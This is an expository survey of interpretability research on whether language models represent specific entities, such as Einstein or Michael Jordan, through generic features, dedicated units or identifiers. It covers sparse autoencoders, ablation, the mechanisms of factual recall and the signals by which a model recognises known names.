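# Whether neural networks build specific people, places and things out of generic features

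## What it would mean for an entity to be built from generic features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts these numbers over many examples until the output is good enough. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "Barack Obama was born in", a good one continues with "Hawaii", so its weights must hold some information about Obama. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, investigate what form that information takes.

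An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or work, such as Albert Einstein, Paris or the Harry Potter books. Einstein and Werner Heisenberg were both famous German physicists, and a network could represent both men with the same few reusable properties, or *generic features*. It could also keep a separate internal unit for each man, or do some of both. The difference matters for *unlearning*, the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. If a network represents Einstein only with features he shares with others, it has no part specific to him that could be deleted.

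### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the vector at each position as a communication channel, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

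Each layer contains *attention* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For example, in "Einstein married", it can copy what the residual stream holds at "Einstein" to the position of "married", where the model has to produce the next word. The MLP handles each position on its own and consists of thousands of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors. The first detects a pattern in the residual stream. The more strongly that pattern is present, the more of the second vector the neuron adds to the stream.

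Names often span several tokens, and much of the model's information about an entity collects at the last one. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that for entities frequent in the training data, the middle-layer vector at that last token is enough to regenerate the whole name. For rarer entities it is not, though the models can still copy the name from the surrounding text. So for someone as famous as Einstein, we can examine that one vector to see what it is made of.

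### Features as directions

Researchers usually assume that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the vector as a sum: if features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature. In their usage, a feature can be as specific as a reference to one famous person. A later neuron detects "physicist" by taking the dot product of the stream with the physicist direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Features whose directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to the physicist direction contribute zero to this sum.

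A space of a thousand dimensions has room for at most a thousand mutually orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are *almost* orthogonal. *Superposition* means using these directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, in which the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the input exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom coincide.

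There are far more people than dimensions, which is the obvious objection to giving each entity its own direction. The objection is weaker because ordinary text very rarely mentions any one person. The lack of an "Einstein neuron" is also only weak evidence that Einstein has no direction of his own. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost.

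### Finding directions and switching them off

If features lie along unknown directions, someone has to find them. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes

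f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from the result:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each number in f(x) belongs to one *latent*. The function σ allows no negative values and helps to keep most of the numbers at zero; a latent is active when its number is above zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, so the approximation x̂ is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training minimises the loss

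L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

to which some designs add an auxiliary term, for instance to revive latents that never fire. The squared distance punishes poor reconstruction, S punishes the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the rate of exchange between the two.

The penalty S is a problem for anyone looking for entities this way. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents, two of which activate for a blue square. A larger SAE can instead learn nine, one per combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Leask and colleagues explain that the penalty favours the nine, even though colour and shape are the real features. By the same logic, a large SAE could develop an Einstein latent when the network itself represents only "physicist", "German" and "famous", so an Einstein latent is evidence about the network and the penalty together.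 Splitting, in which a broad latent gives way to narrow ones, and absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over cases from a broad one, are related problems.

Finding a direction also leaves open whether the network makes any use of it. *Ablation* tests this: switch the part off and see what the model can no longer do. To ablate a direction v of length 1, one subtracts from the stream h whatever lies along v:

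h ← h − (h·v) v

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the missing component back if it is removed at only one. The behaviour under study fell from 21 of 50 completions to 9 on one half of the test items and from 23 to 5 on the other, so even removal at every layer did not eliminate it. Removing whole components such as neurons raises a further problem, because they have no natural "off" value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares three substitutes: zero, the component's average output, and its output on some other input. The choice made little difference when removing the parts that a prediction depended on, but a large difference in the reverse test, which keeps only those parts and replaces everything else. In that test, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with outputs from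 other inputs.

### Three hypotheses

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) borrows an example from neuroscience that also works well for people and places. Suppose neurons have to represent coloured shapes. One scheme has a neuron for every combination of colour and shape, including one for "red circle". Another has separate neurons for colours and shapes, so a red circle activates the red neuron and the circle neuron.

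Under the *sum hypothesis*, Einstein is only a bundle of generic features, like a red circle in the scheme with separate colours and shapes. Every feature in his vector should therefore also appear in the vectors of other people. Apart from SAE artefacts, no neuron or direction should respond only to him. Any ablation that damages the model's representation of Einstein should also damage its representations of other people, to the extent that they share the ablated feature. The model should also confuse him with anyone whose bundle is close to his.

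Under the own-unit hypothesis, the network has a neuron or direction specifically for Einstein, much like the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind calls features this narrow *microfeatures*. Its example is "is Michael Jordan", in contrast to a *macrofeature* such as "first name is George". Ablating the Einstein unit should remove everything about Einstein without affecting Heisenberg, and ablating a general "physicist" direction should make little difference to either. Olah notes that a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, would find "red" even if every neuron stood for one pairing, because the probe can add up all the pairings that include red. So finding "physicist" in Einstein's vector with a probe does not refute the own-unit hypothesis.

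Under the *identifier hypothesis*, Einstein has a component of his own that works like a library call number. An early layer writes it, and later layers use it to retrieve "physicist", "German" and "famous", which they also retrieve for other people. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses similar "ID" vectors, which may encode information by reference instead of by value. The hypothesis's distinctive prediction is that ablating the identifier early should also remove the shared attributes, since nothing then retrieves them, while ablating it after they have been retrieved should leave them in place. Writing the identifier into a sentence that lacks the name should also make the model retrieve the facts. In a test of this kind, Yona and colleagues took a neuron they had linked to Obama and activated it at the placeholder X in the question "Who is the spouse of X?" Success in this test counts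 against a pure sum, but separating the identifier hypothesis from the own-unit hypothesis also requires checking whether the later layers bring in features that other people use too.

A network may use both schemes. It may have dedicated units for famous entities and represent obscure ones only as sums of generic features, or it may identify specific entities in early layers and represent mostly shared attributes in late ones.

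### Einstein and Heisenberg as vectors

A small example makes the stakes concrete. Let

Einstein = physicist + German + famous + e

Heisenberg = physicist + German + famous + h

where all five directions have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The *entity-specific components* are e and h, whatever each man does not share.

Suppose someone tries to remove Einstein from the model by ablating "physicist". Einstein becomes German + famous + e, and Heisenberg becomes German + famous + h. The ablation removes the profession from every physicist but leaves e, which still distinguishes Einstein from everyone else.

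Ablating e works better. It leaves Heisenberg's vector, which contains no e, unchanged and reduces Einstein's to physicist + German + famous. Whether this counts as removing Einstein depends on what the remover wanted, since the general description remains but no longer identifies him. Ablating both e and h makes the two vectors identical, so a later layer that receives only these vectors cannot treat the men differently.

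The effect on particular facts depends on how the network stores them. A simple model of storage is the Hebbian memory, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses to analyse MLPs. The memory is a sum of terms, one per fact, each pairing a key (the person) with a value (say, the spouse). Presenting a key returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its own key with the one presented. With the vectors above, presenting Heisenberg returns Heisenberg's spouse with weight 4 and Einstein's spouse with weight 3. The difference of 1 in favour of the right answer comes entirely from h.

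Removing "physicist" from the presented vector lowers the weights to 3 and 2, and the model still outputs the right spouse. Removing h instead leaves the weights tied at 3 and 3. The shared features add equal weight to the right and wrong answers, so only the specific component, h, gives the right answer more weight.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured how the vectors for categories such as "dog" relate to those for parent categories such as "mammal" in 44 vision and language models. The offset that distinguishes a child from its parent was approximately orthogonal to the parent, as in the example. The cosine between child and parent (1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal) averaged about 0.72. Taken at face value, that makes the offset, which is the part specific to the child, nearly as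 long as the parent vector. Sibling offsets, however, were not orthogonal to each other. Their cosine was about −0.30, so they pointed partly in opposite directions.

If e and h stood in that relation, ablating e would also remove 9 percent of the squared length of Heisenberg's own component. That is a modest loss for one neighbour, but every sibling would lose something. These measurements concern categories, not individual people, and part of the −0.30 may come from arithmetic, since offsets from something close to an average have to oppose one another to some degree.

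A tidy geometric split between a concept's general and specific parts is weak evidence that a network works with the two parts separately, which takes an intervention to show. On one influential account, "bird" keeps the "animal" component and adds an orthogonal one for the kind of animal, so a model can change the kind while keeping the general concept "animal" intact. Nava and Wyart (2026) set out to refine this account in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They derive approximately the same arrangement from the fact that words for related things appear near each other in text. They also find it in word2vec, a method for making word vectors that has no layers and computes nothing further with them.

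### What twenty attributes can do

A defender of the sum hypothesis could reply that three features are too few. Adding "played the violin" and "born in Ulm" separates Einstein from Heisenberg without any e. This is a good reply, and the arithmetic supports it. Olah's densest code gives 16 coloured shapes distinct labels with only 4 on-off neurons. Likewise, twenty yes-or-no attributes have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, enough to give about a million entities a label each.

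Twenty yes-or-no attributes are enough to distinguish a million entities only if each entity has a different combination, and real attributes aren't assigned to avoid repeats. If coin tosses decided the twenty answers for each entity, more than half of the entities would share their combination with another, and it would take about forty attributes to make repeats unlikely. Real attributes are also correlated (German physicists are likely to have German names), so the number needed is higher still, though it is far smaller than the thousands of dimensions in a residual stream.

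A measurement on real models is consistent with this. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 7,800 entities to test how well the vectors for mentions of the same entity cluster together and apart from those of other entities. When the vectors of Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized open model, were reduced from 4,096 numbers to 20, the score was 0.90 out of 1, only 3 percent below the full-size result. This shows that a compact representation can identify an entity, but not whether that representation is built from generic features. The twenty numbers vary continuously, the compression method selects them because they separate entities, and nobody has shown that they correspond to features such as "physicist" or "German".

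A label, moreover, is not a fact. No combination of "physicist", "German" and "famous" implies the name of a person's spouse. The Google DeepMind team describes such cases as pure memorisation: knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help with Donovan Mitchell's. (Many facts are less pure, and rules of thumb get part of the way, as when a name hints at a nationality.)

If each of K keys may go with any of V values, there are V^K possible tables. Garcia and colleagues state that a network able to hold any of these tables needs a number of parameters at least proportional to K log V. For a million people and a million candidate spouses, that is about 20 million bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates that language models can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so this one relation would need some 6 to 10 million parameters, and the next equally arbitrary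 relation would need as many again. Twenty attributes can identify which row of the table to read, but the model must still store what the row contains.

This makes the hypotheses harder to tell apart. For example, a residual stream could hold only generic features, while an MLP neuron's detector is the sum of Einstein's twenty attribute directions, with a threshold that is met only when all twenty are present. When the neuron fires, it writes his spouse's name. The stream would fit the sum hypothesis, but the neuron would be as specific to Einstein as anything on the own-unit hypothesis. Whether Einstein is built from generic features therefore depends on whether the question is about the vectors passing through the network or the weights that act on them.

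### Representation and removal

In each case, therefore, how the network represents an entity is a separate question from whether someone can remove it cleanly. The network might represent Einstein as a sum of generic features, through a unit of his own, or through an identifier. Removing him cleanly would mean that the model no longer produces the information it held about him, while its information about Heisenberg, physics and Germany stays intact.

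Even if a network has a feature e for an entity, deleting e may affect much else, because a part can be necessary for many things at once. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) located the attention heads and MLP blocks that five language models relied on for each of six tasks, then ablated them. Ablating a task's own parts reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's parts did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of locating the parts and 5.4 with another. Individual neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4 percent of those that mattered on a typical example. The tasks were things like addition and multiple-choice science questions, not people, so the figures do not transfer directly to entities. But entities may present the same problem, in that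 the parts that are easy to find are widely shared and the specific parts account for little of the computation.

The network can also store several routes to the same fact. Deleting the features that fire on "Einstein" may leave intact those that fire on "the theory of relativity" and lead back to his name. A method that edits weights also changes numbers that serve many entities at once, unlike the ideal subtraction in the vector example. How far the damage spreads depends on how those entities happen to overlap.

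Nor does suppressing an entity without affecting others show that it had its own component. Even if Einstein were purely a sum of generic features, with no entity-specific component e, someone could add a new component that reacts only to the full combination and blocks the output, leaving "physicist" and "German" unchanged. That would suppress the entity without deleting anything, and the knowledge might return once the block was removed. In either case, the test is to question the model about the entity in several different ways, and then about its neighbours, the entities that share the most features with it.

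## How a model looks up the sport an athlete plays

Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model should continue with "basketball". Many other people are named Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names, find what it has stored about the full name, and carry the sport to the end of the sentence, where it predicts the next word. Researchers have traced these steps in several models, and their results are evidence about whether the part specific to an entity lies in the vectors that pass through a network or in the weights that act on them.

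### Three steps from name to answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts about a subject. It used about 1,200 factual queries per model, all answered correctly. First, the early MLP layers write many attributes of the subject into the residual stream at the last token of its name. Next, information about the relation, here "plays the sport of", moves to the final position of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use that information to fetch the matching attribute from that last token of the name.

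To find out when information reaches the final position, the researchers blocked that position from attending to the athlete's name, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred at earlier layers, so the relation (playing a sport) reaches the final position before the attribute (which sport).

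To see what information the model holds at the name's position, they treated the vector there as if it were the model's final output and listed the words that scored highest. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 lowered this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention there lowered it by less than 30 percent. The measure is loose because it counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they are true of it. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Thailand and Bangkok as well as Indonesia and Jakarta.

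In the last step, for 68 percent of the queries in GPT-2, the model's eventual answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. That word had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, so the attention heads were selecting one attribute from many.

### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

In December 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts that tried to trace the lookup beyond layers to individual neurons. The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with a worked example about golf to avoid favouring any of the three sports. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. This high threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses, though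 some could still get through.

Working back from the answer, the team found that one attention head, number 20 in layer 16, played a large part in fetching the sport from the final token of the athlete's name. They replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe built from that head's weights. The probe takes the dot product of the name's vector with one direction per sport. Accuracy fell only from 100 percent, which the filter guaranteed, to 98 percent. When they applied the same probe to earlier layers, it identified the sport correctly for about 90 percent of athletes by layer 6.

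The probe could still read the sport there fairly well, though slightly less well, when the input was only the athlete's name. So the model looks up Jordan's sport when it processes his name, before any question about him. The team calls the result a *multi-token embedding*. A model stores a vector for every token, and its early layers in effect supply one for every familiar name that spans several tokens.

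Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the position of the surname. Attention in later layers hardly matters for the lookup, and the team could replace its outputs with their averages with little effect on it. For athletes with two-token names, the input to layer 2 is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. These come from separate tables, so "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname.

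That left five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6, which take in the sum of two name vectors and produce an output from which the sport can be read. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86 percent of the athletes in a filtered set, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. Google DeepMind took the model's weights unchanged from Pythia and did not train it for this task.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

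The task is hard because a sum of name vectors does not distinguish real names from mixed-up ones. Suppose that "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan" each contribute 1 to a neuron's input and that the neuron fires above 1.5. It fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because the inputs for the two real players always add up to the same total as the inputs for the two mixtures. If both real players are above the threshold, at least one mixture must be too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this the parallelogram constraint and find that it also shapes how models add numbers.

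The *single-step hypothesis* is that the network averages this noise out across many neurons. Each neuron responds to the names of several athletes and outputs every fact the model has stored about them. Each athlete activates a different set of neurons. All of Jordan's neurons would output "basketball", while the stray facts they output about other athletes would differ from neuron to neuron and largely cancel. If so, the five layers should work in parallel, each reading the name directly. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Jordan, since they respond to his name whichever fact the prompt is about.

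The team tested the first prediction by cutting the connections between pairs of layers, replacing what one layer passed to another with an average. Performance dropped, most sharply when they cut connections from layer 2, so later layers build on what earlier ones compute. This is weak evidence by itself, because layer 2 might only apply a fixed change that later layers have adapted to.

The test of the second prediction is more informative. The team found nine facts about Jordan that the model could recall, switched off each neuron in turn, and recorded how much the probability of each correct answer changed. If the neurons detected Jordan and then output all the facts about him, the pattern of changes across neurons should have been similar for all nine facts. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year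 of an Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

A further test asked where the name's two halves come together. For any neuron, let E stand for its average activation. The team computed

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither)

This measure is 0 for a neuron that only adds up the two halves, 1 for one that fires only when both are present, and −1 for one that fires when either is present. The team then calculated how much of the total excess arose inside the neurons that feed the sport-fetching head. The median was about 23 percent, and earlier layers supplied the rest. The calculation involves several subjective choices, and the team did not want to rely on it too heavily, but its result agrees with the other two tests.

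*Hash and lookup* is a two-stage alternative. The first layers scramble the sum of name vectors into a new vector called the hash. Each name's hash is nearly orthogonal to every other name's, even when the two share a first or last name. Later layers match the hash against stored athletes. Once "Michael Jordan" no longer overlaps with "Michael Duncan", a neuron can respond to every basketball player and ignore the mixtures. A pure hash would work much like the call number in the identifier hypothesis, since it would hold no information about Jordan's life and would only be used to find it.

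The pure form of this hypothesis also fails. If it were true, the sport would be unreadable during the hashing stage and then appear suddenly. But newly trained probes were about 50 percent accurate on the raw sum of the name vectors, where chance is 33 percent, and their accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing would also treat known and unknown names the same way, but the early MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names.

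A weaker version is still possible, in which the early layers mostly pull overlapping names apart but also store some information about sports. The team found that claim very hard to falsify. They measured how far each layer moved real names away from the parallelogram they form with their mixtures, on a scale from 0 (intact) to 1 (mixtures no closer to the real names than random unknown names are). Most of the trained layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, while layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training had evidently made the layers better at separating overlapping names.

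One experiment tried to isolate what is specific to each athlete by subtracting from that athlete's vector everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' vectors. A neuron associated with baseball could still pick out baseball players from what remained, with a score of about 0.60 where chance is 0.50. This seemed at first to reveal an athlete-specific component, but the team later saw that it proves little. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the subtraction can miss part of the shared direction, and the neuron may simply be responding to that part. Any attempt to find an entity-specific component by subtracting the neighbours' vectors has the same problem.

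### Little structure to find

The baseball neuron, in layer 5, was the clearest single part the team found. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete about 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron represented a category with hundreds of members, and it also responded to seemingly unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

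The team concluded that the lookup as a whole spans several MLP layers, and they could not localise it to specific neurons or to any one layer. This seems to conflict with later reports of single neurons for particular people in the model Qwen2.5-7B.

The team also argued that the failure was to be expected. When a network can solve a task with a general rule, its intermediate steps should match the rule's steps, and researchers can look for them. But a network mostly has to memorise facts such as an athlete's sport or LeBron James's team, and training doesn't favour a tidy way of storing them. Using one neuron per athlete, for example, would be easy to interpret but would waste neurons.

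This is plausible given the sizes involved. Choosing among three sports takes about 1.6 bits, so storing the sports of 1,500 athletes takes roughly 2,400 bits. The five layers have about 10,000 neurons each and about 250 million weights between them, though those weights also hold everything else the layers do. Very many settings of the weights would give the same 1,500 answers. The team acknowledged that so few facts left the problem underdetermined, and they did not rule out that others might find a simpler description. They advised treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying its output.

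### Partial answers that add up

The sport is easier to trace after the lookup. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the same Pythia model on 106 prompts covering ten relations. A transformer's score for each possible next word is approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads and MLP layers, so they could measure how much each part added to the score for "basketball". They could also divide an attention head's contribution into the part that came from the name and the part that came from the words of the question.

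Researchers found four kinds of contribution to the model's answer. *Subject heads* attend to the name and promote words associated with it, such as "basketball" or "NBA" for Jordan. *Relation heads* attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, largely regardless of the athlete. *Mixed heads* do both, and the MLP layers at the final position also promote many sports. The model answers "basketball" because these contributions overlap on that word, though many of them could not produce the answer alone.

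Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with divisibility by 6. A number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, and then 1.5 is subtracted from the total. The result is positive only for multiples of 6, although no step tests for divisibility by 6.

Subject heads extract facts about the subject even when those facts are irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head still extracts "basketball", and the model answers correctly only because other contributions favour countries. Such extra contributions are visible in the output. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranked "football" first, but its top six also included golf, baseball, hockey and "quarterback". A head that extracts sports extracted none for Stephen Hawking, so it reads something in the name's vector instead of assigning a sport to everyone.

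The set of prompts is small, and Chughtai and colleagues did not try to establish how much each mechanism matters. They describe the boundary around mixed heads as somewhat fuzzy, but they found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. A subject head for sport works on any athlete, so by this stage the model is handling Jordan's sport with parts that it also uses for other people.

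### Relations as linear maps

If one head can read the sport from any athlete's vector, then "plays the sport of" may amount to a single fixed operation on such vectors. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J. They approximated the model's computation from the subject's vector s to the output vector o by

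o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W describes how the output changes when the subject's vector changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector b is a constant offset, and β is a single scaling number for the whole model. The formula was then tested on other subjects to see whether it led to the same next word as the full model.

The linear map did so for a majority of subjects in 48 percent of the relations. For "plays the sport of", it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, perhaps because later layers remove information about the name to make room for predicting the next word. It did poorly on the raw vector of the name, before the early layers had added information to it. So the map can read out the result of the lookup but cannot do the lookup.

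The formula also runs backwards. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist instead of a trumpeter, one adds to his vector

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the output for "trumpet" and o′ the output for "guitar". (In practice Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that drops the weakest directions.) On the relations they examined closely, this edit worked about as well as swapping in the whole vector of a real guitarist. The model therefore uses the direction that the map identifies, which a probe alone would not have shown.

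For some relations, no linear method worked well. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer.

The sports result is limited evidence about entities in general. There are few sports, and thousands of athletes share each one, so a network can give each sport its own direction and reuse it across athletes. But the name of a company's chief executive is an attribute that hardly any other company shares. To look up a fact like that, a model would have to produce something more specific than a generic attribute, and the evidence from athletes does not settle how it does so.

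### Newer models

Work since 2025 has kept the outline of this account but complicated the details. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave an 18-layer model almost the same prompt about Jordan. They replaced its MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs using only a few active features at a time. Two paths led to "basketball". One started from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, while the other started from Jordan's name and promoted basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path, as the additive account predicts.

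A complicated mixture of features was active at the "Jordan" token. One feature in layer 1 responded to the pair "Michael Jordan", others responded to various celebrities, and some responded to Jordan along with unrelated things, including one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". The layer 1 feature looks like a unit dedicated to Michael Jordan, but, as with an SAE, the training penalty on using many features at once may have produced it. Also, on varied prompts, the largest replacement model's most likely next word matched the original model's only about half the time.

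In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) more directly challenged the claim that early MLP layers do the lookup. They compared 17 models, switching off either attention or the MLP at the last name token, five layers at a time, and measured how many of each model's top predicted words still related to the subject. In the GPT models and some of the LLaMA models, switching off early MLP layers reduced this number most. In most of the Qwen models, switching off early attention also reduced it severely, and the researchers conclude that these models store much of their factual knowledge in attention.

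That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Early attention also brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Without it, the later layers would have only a surname, and the lookup would fail even if attention stored no facts. A different test in the same paper points the other way. It uses causal tracing, which garbles the name and then restores internal values one at a time to see which bring the answer back. When Choe and colleagues disabled the most important MLP layer in a small Qwen model, the restored effect fell by 84 percent, compared with 8 percent for the most important attention layer. They argue that this test underrates attention because information can bypass a blocked layer. That is possible, but where Qwen models store these facts remains unsettled.

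The claim that models join word pieces has held up better. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) took words that a model normally reads as one token, split them, and studied how the model reassembled them. Attention in the early layers brought in a signal from the preceding pieces, and the MLP combined it with the current piece. It is not yet known whether names that always span several tokens work the same way. Some evidence suggests that their vectors hold more than joined tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* regenerated names from middle-layer vectors at the last token with up to 64 percent success, compared with 51 percent from a plain average of the token embeddings.

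Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied how the components that recall facts develop during training, using 40 snapshots of the model OLMo-7B and its final version. One of their ten relations was the sport that an athlete plays. The number of attention heads that contributed broadly, to all parts of a sentence, increased from 94 to 233. The number that contributed only to the answer for a particular fact increased from 11 to 99, but the heads in this group kept changing. Of the heads that were in the group in either the last snapshot or the final model, only about a fifth were in it in both, though a long stretch of training separated the two. The set of heads that serves one fact can therefore be temporary, even within a single model. The MLP layers were more stable.

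### A specific lookup with shared results

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes combining features from recalling facts, and sketches how one MLP layer could do both at the "Jordan" token. The sketch is idealised, but the distinction helps make sense of the athlete results. "Plays basketball" is a generic feature that can be read along one direction for hundreds of players, and the same attention heads retrieve it for all of them. The step from "Michael" and "Jordan" to that feature is specific to the pair of names, and no rule about first names and surnames could replace it.

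This gives the sum hypothesis some support, but only for sport and only for the vectors that the lookup produces. Those vectors may contain more than generic features, because the DeepMind study read out only one attribute, with three possible values. Jordan's vector could also hold an "is Michael Jordan" component. The weights must contain something specific to Jordan, but this gives little support to the own-unit hypothesis, because that something seems to be a pattern across thousands of shared neurons.

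Nobody in these studies tried to delete a single athlete from the weights, but the results suggest what would happen. Removing the basketball direction would damage the model's knowledge of every basketball player. Removing the neurons that matter most for Jordan's sport would also affect what the model knows about other athletes, where that knowledge depends on the same neurons. It would probably leave much of the model's knowledge of his draft year intact, since different neurons matter for different facts. Some of this knowledge may also be stored outside the early MLP layers. For 30 percent of the answers that attention extracted in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked part of the name to the attribute.

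Checking that such a deletion had worked would also be difficult. Without Jordan's contribution, the relation heads would still promote sports, so the model would keep naming one and would sometimes be right by luck. A wrong answer wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, either. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and the model gave the true answer only 2 percent of the time. When they applied their linear map to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54 percent of cases and was among the top three in 71 percent.

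## How a model tells names it knows from names it does not

The Google DeepMind team studied only athletes whose sport the model could name. But models also get questions about names they have no facts on, and a question about an invented player looks much like one about Michael Jordan. A language model always produces some next word, so it may make up an answer, which researchers call *hallucination*. Developers therefore train chat models to decline such questions. To decline only those, a model needs an internal sign of whether it recognises a name. Thousands of entities would share that sign, so it would be a generic feature, though it describes the model's own knowledge.

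### The search for a recognition signal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sign that a model knows a name in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them, such as who directed a film. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are rough, since a model can guess a song's genre without knowing the song.

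They then examined sparse autoencoder latents at the last token of each name. Each latent received a separation score

s = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the fraction of known entities on which the latent is active, and f_unknown the same fraction for unknown entities. To find latents for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for the four types of entity and ranked each latent by its lowest score, so a latent that worked only for films could not win. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2 percent of tokens in ordinary text.

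The best known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on "Michael Jordan", and the best unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan". The same two latents also separate *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". "Turquoise" and "Submarine" are ordinary words, so the model must be responding to the combination.

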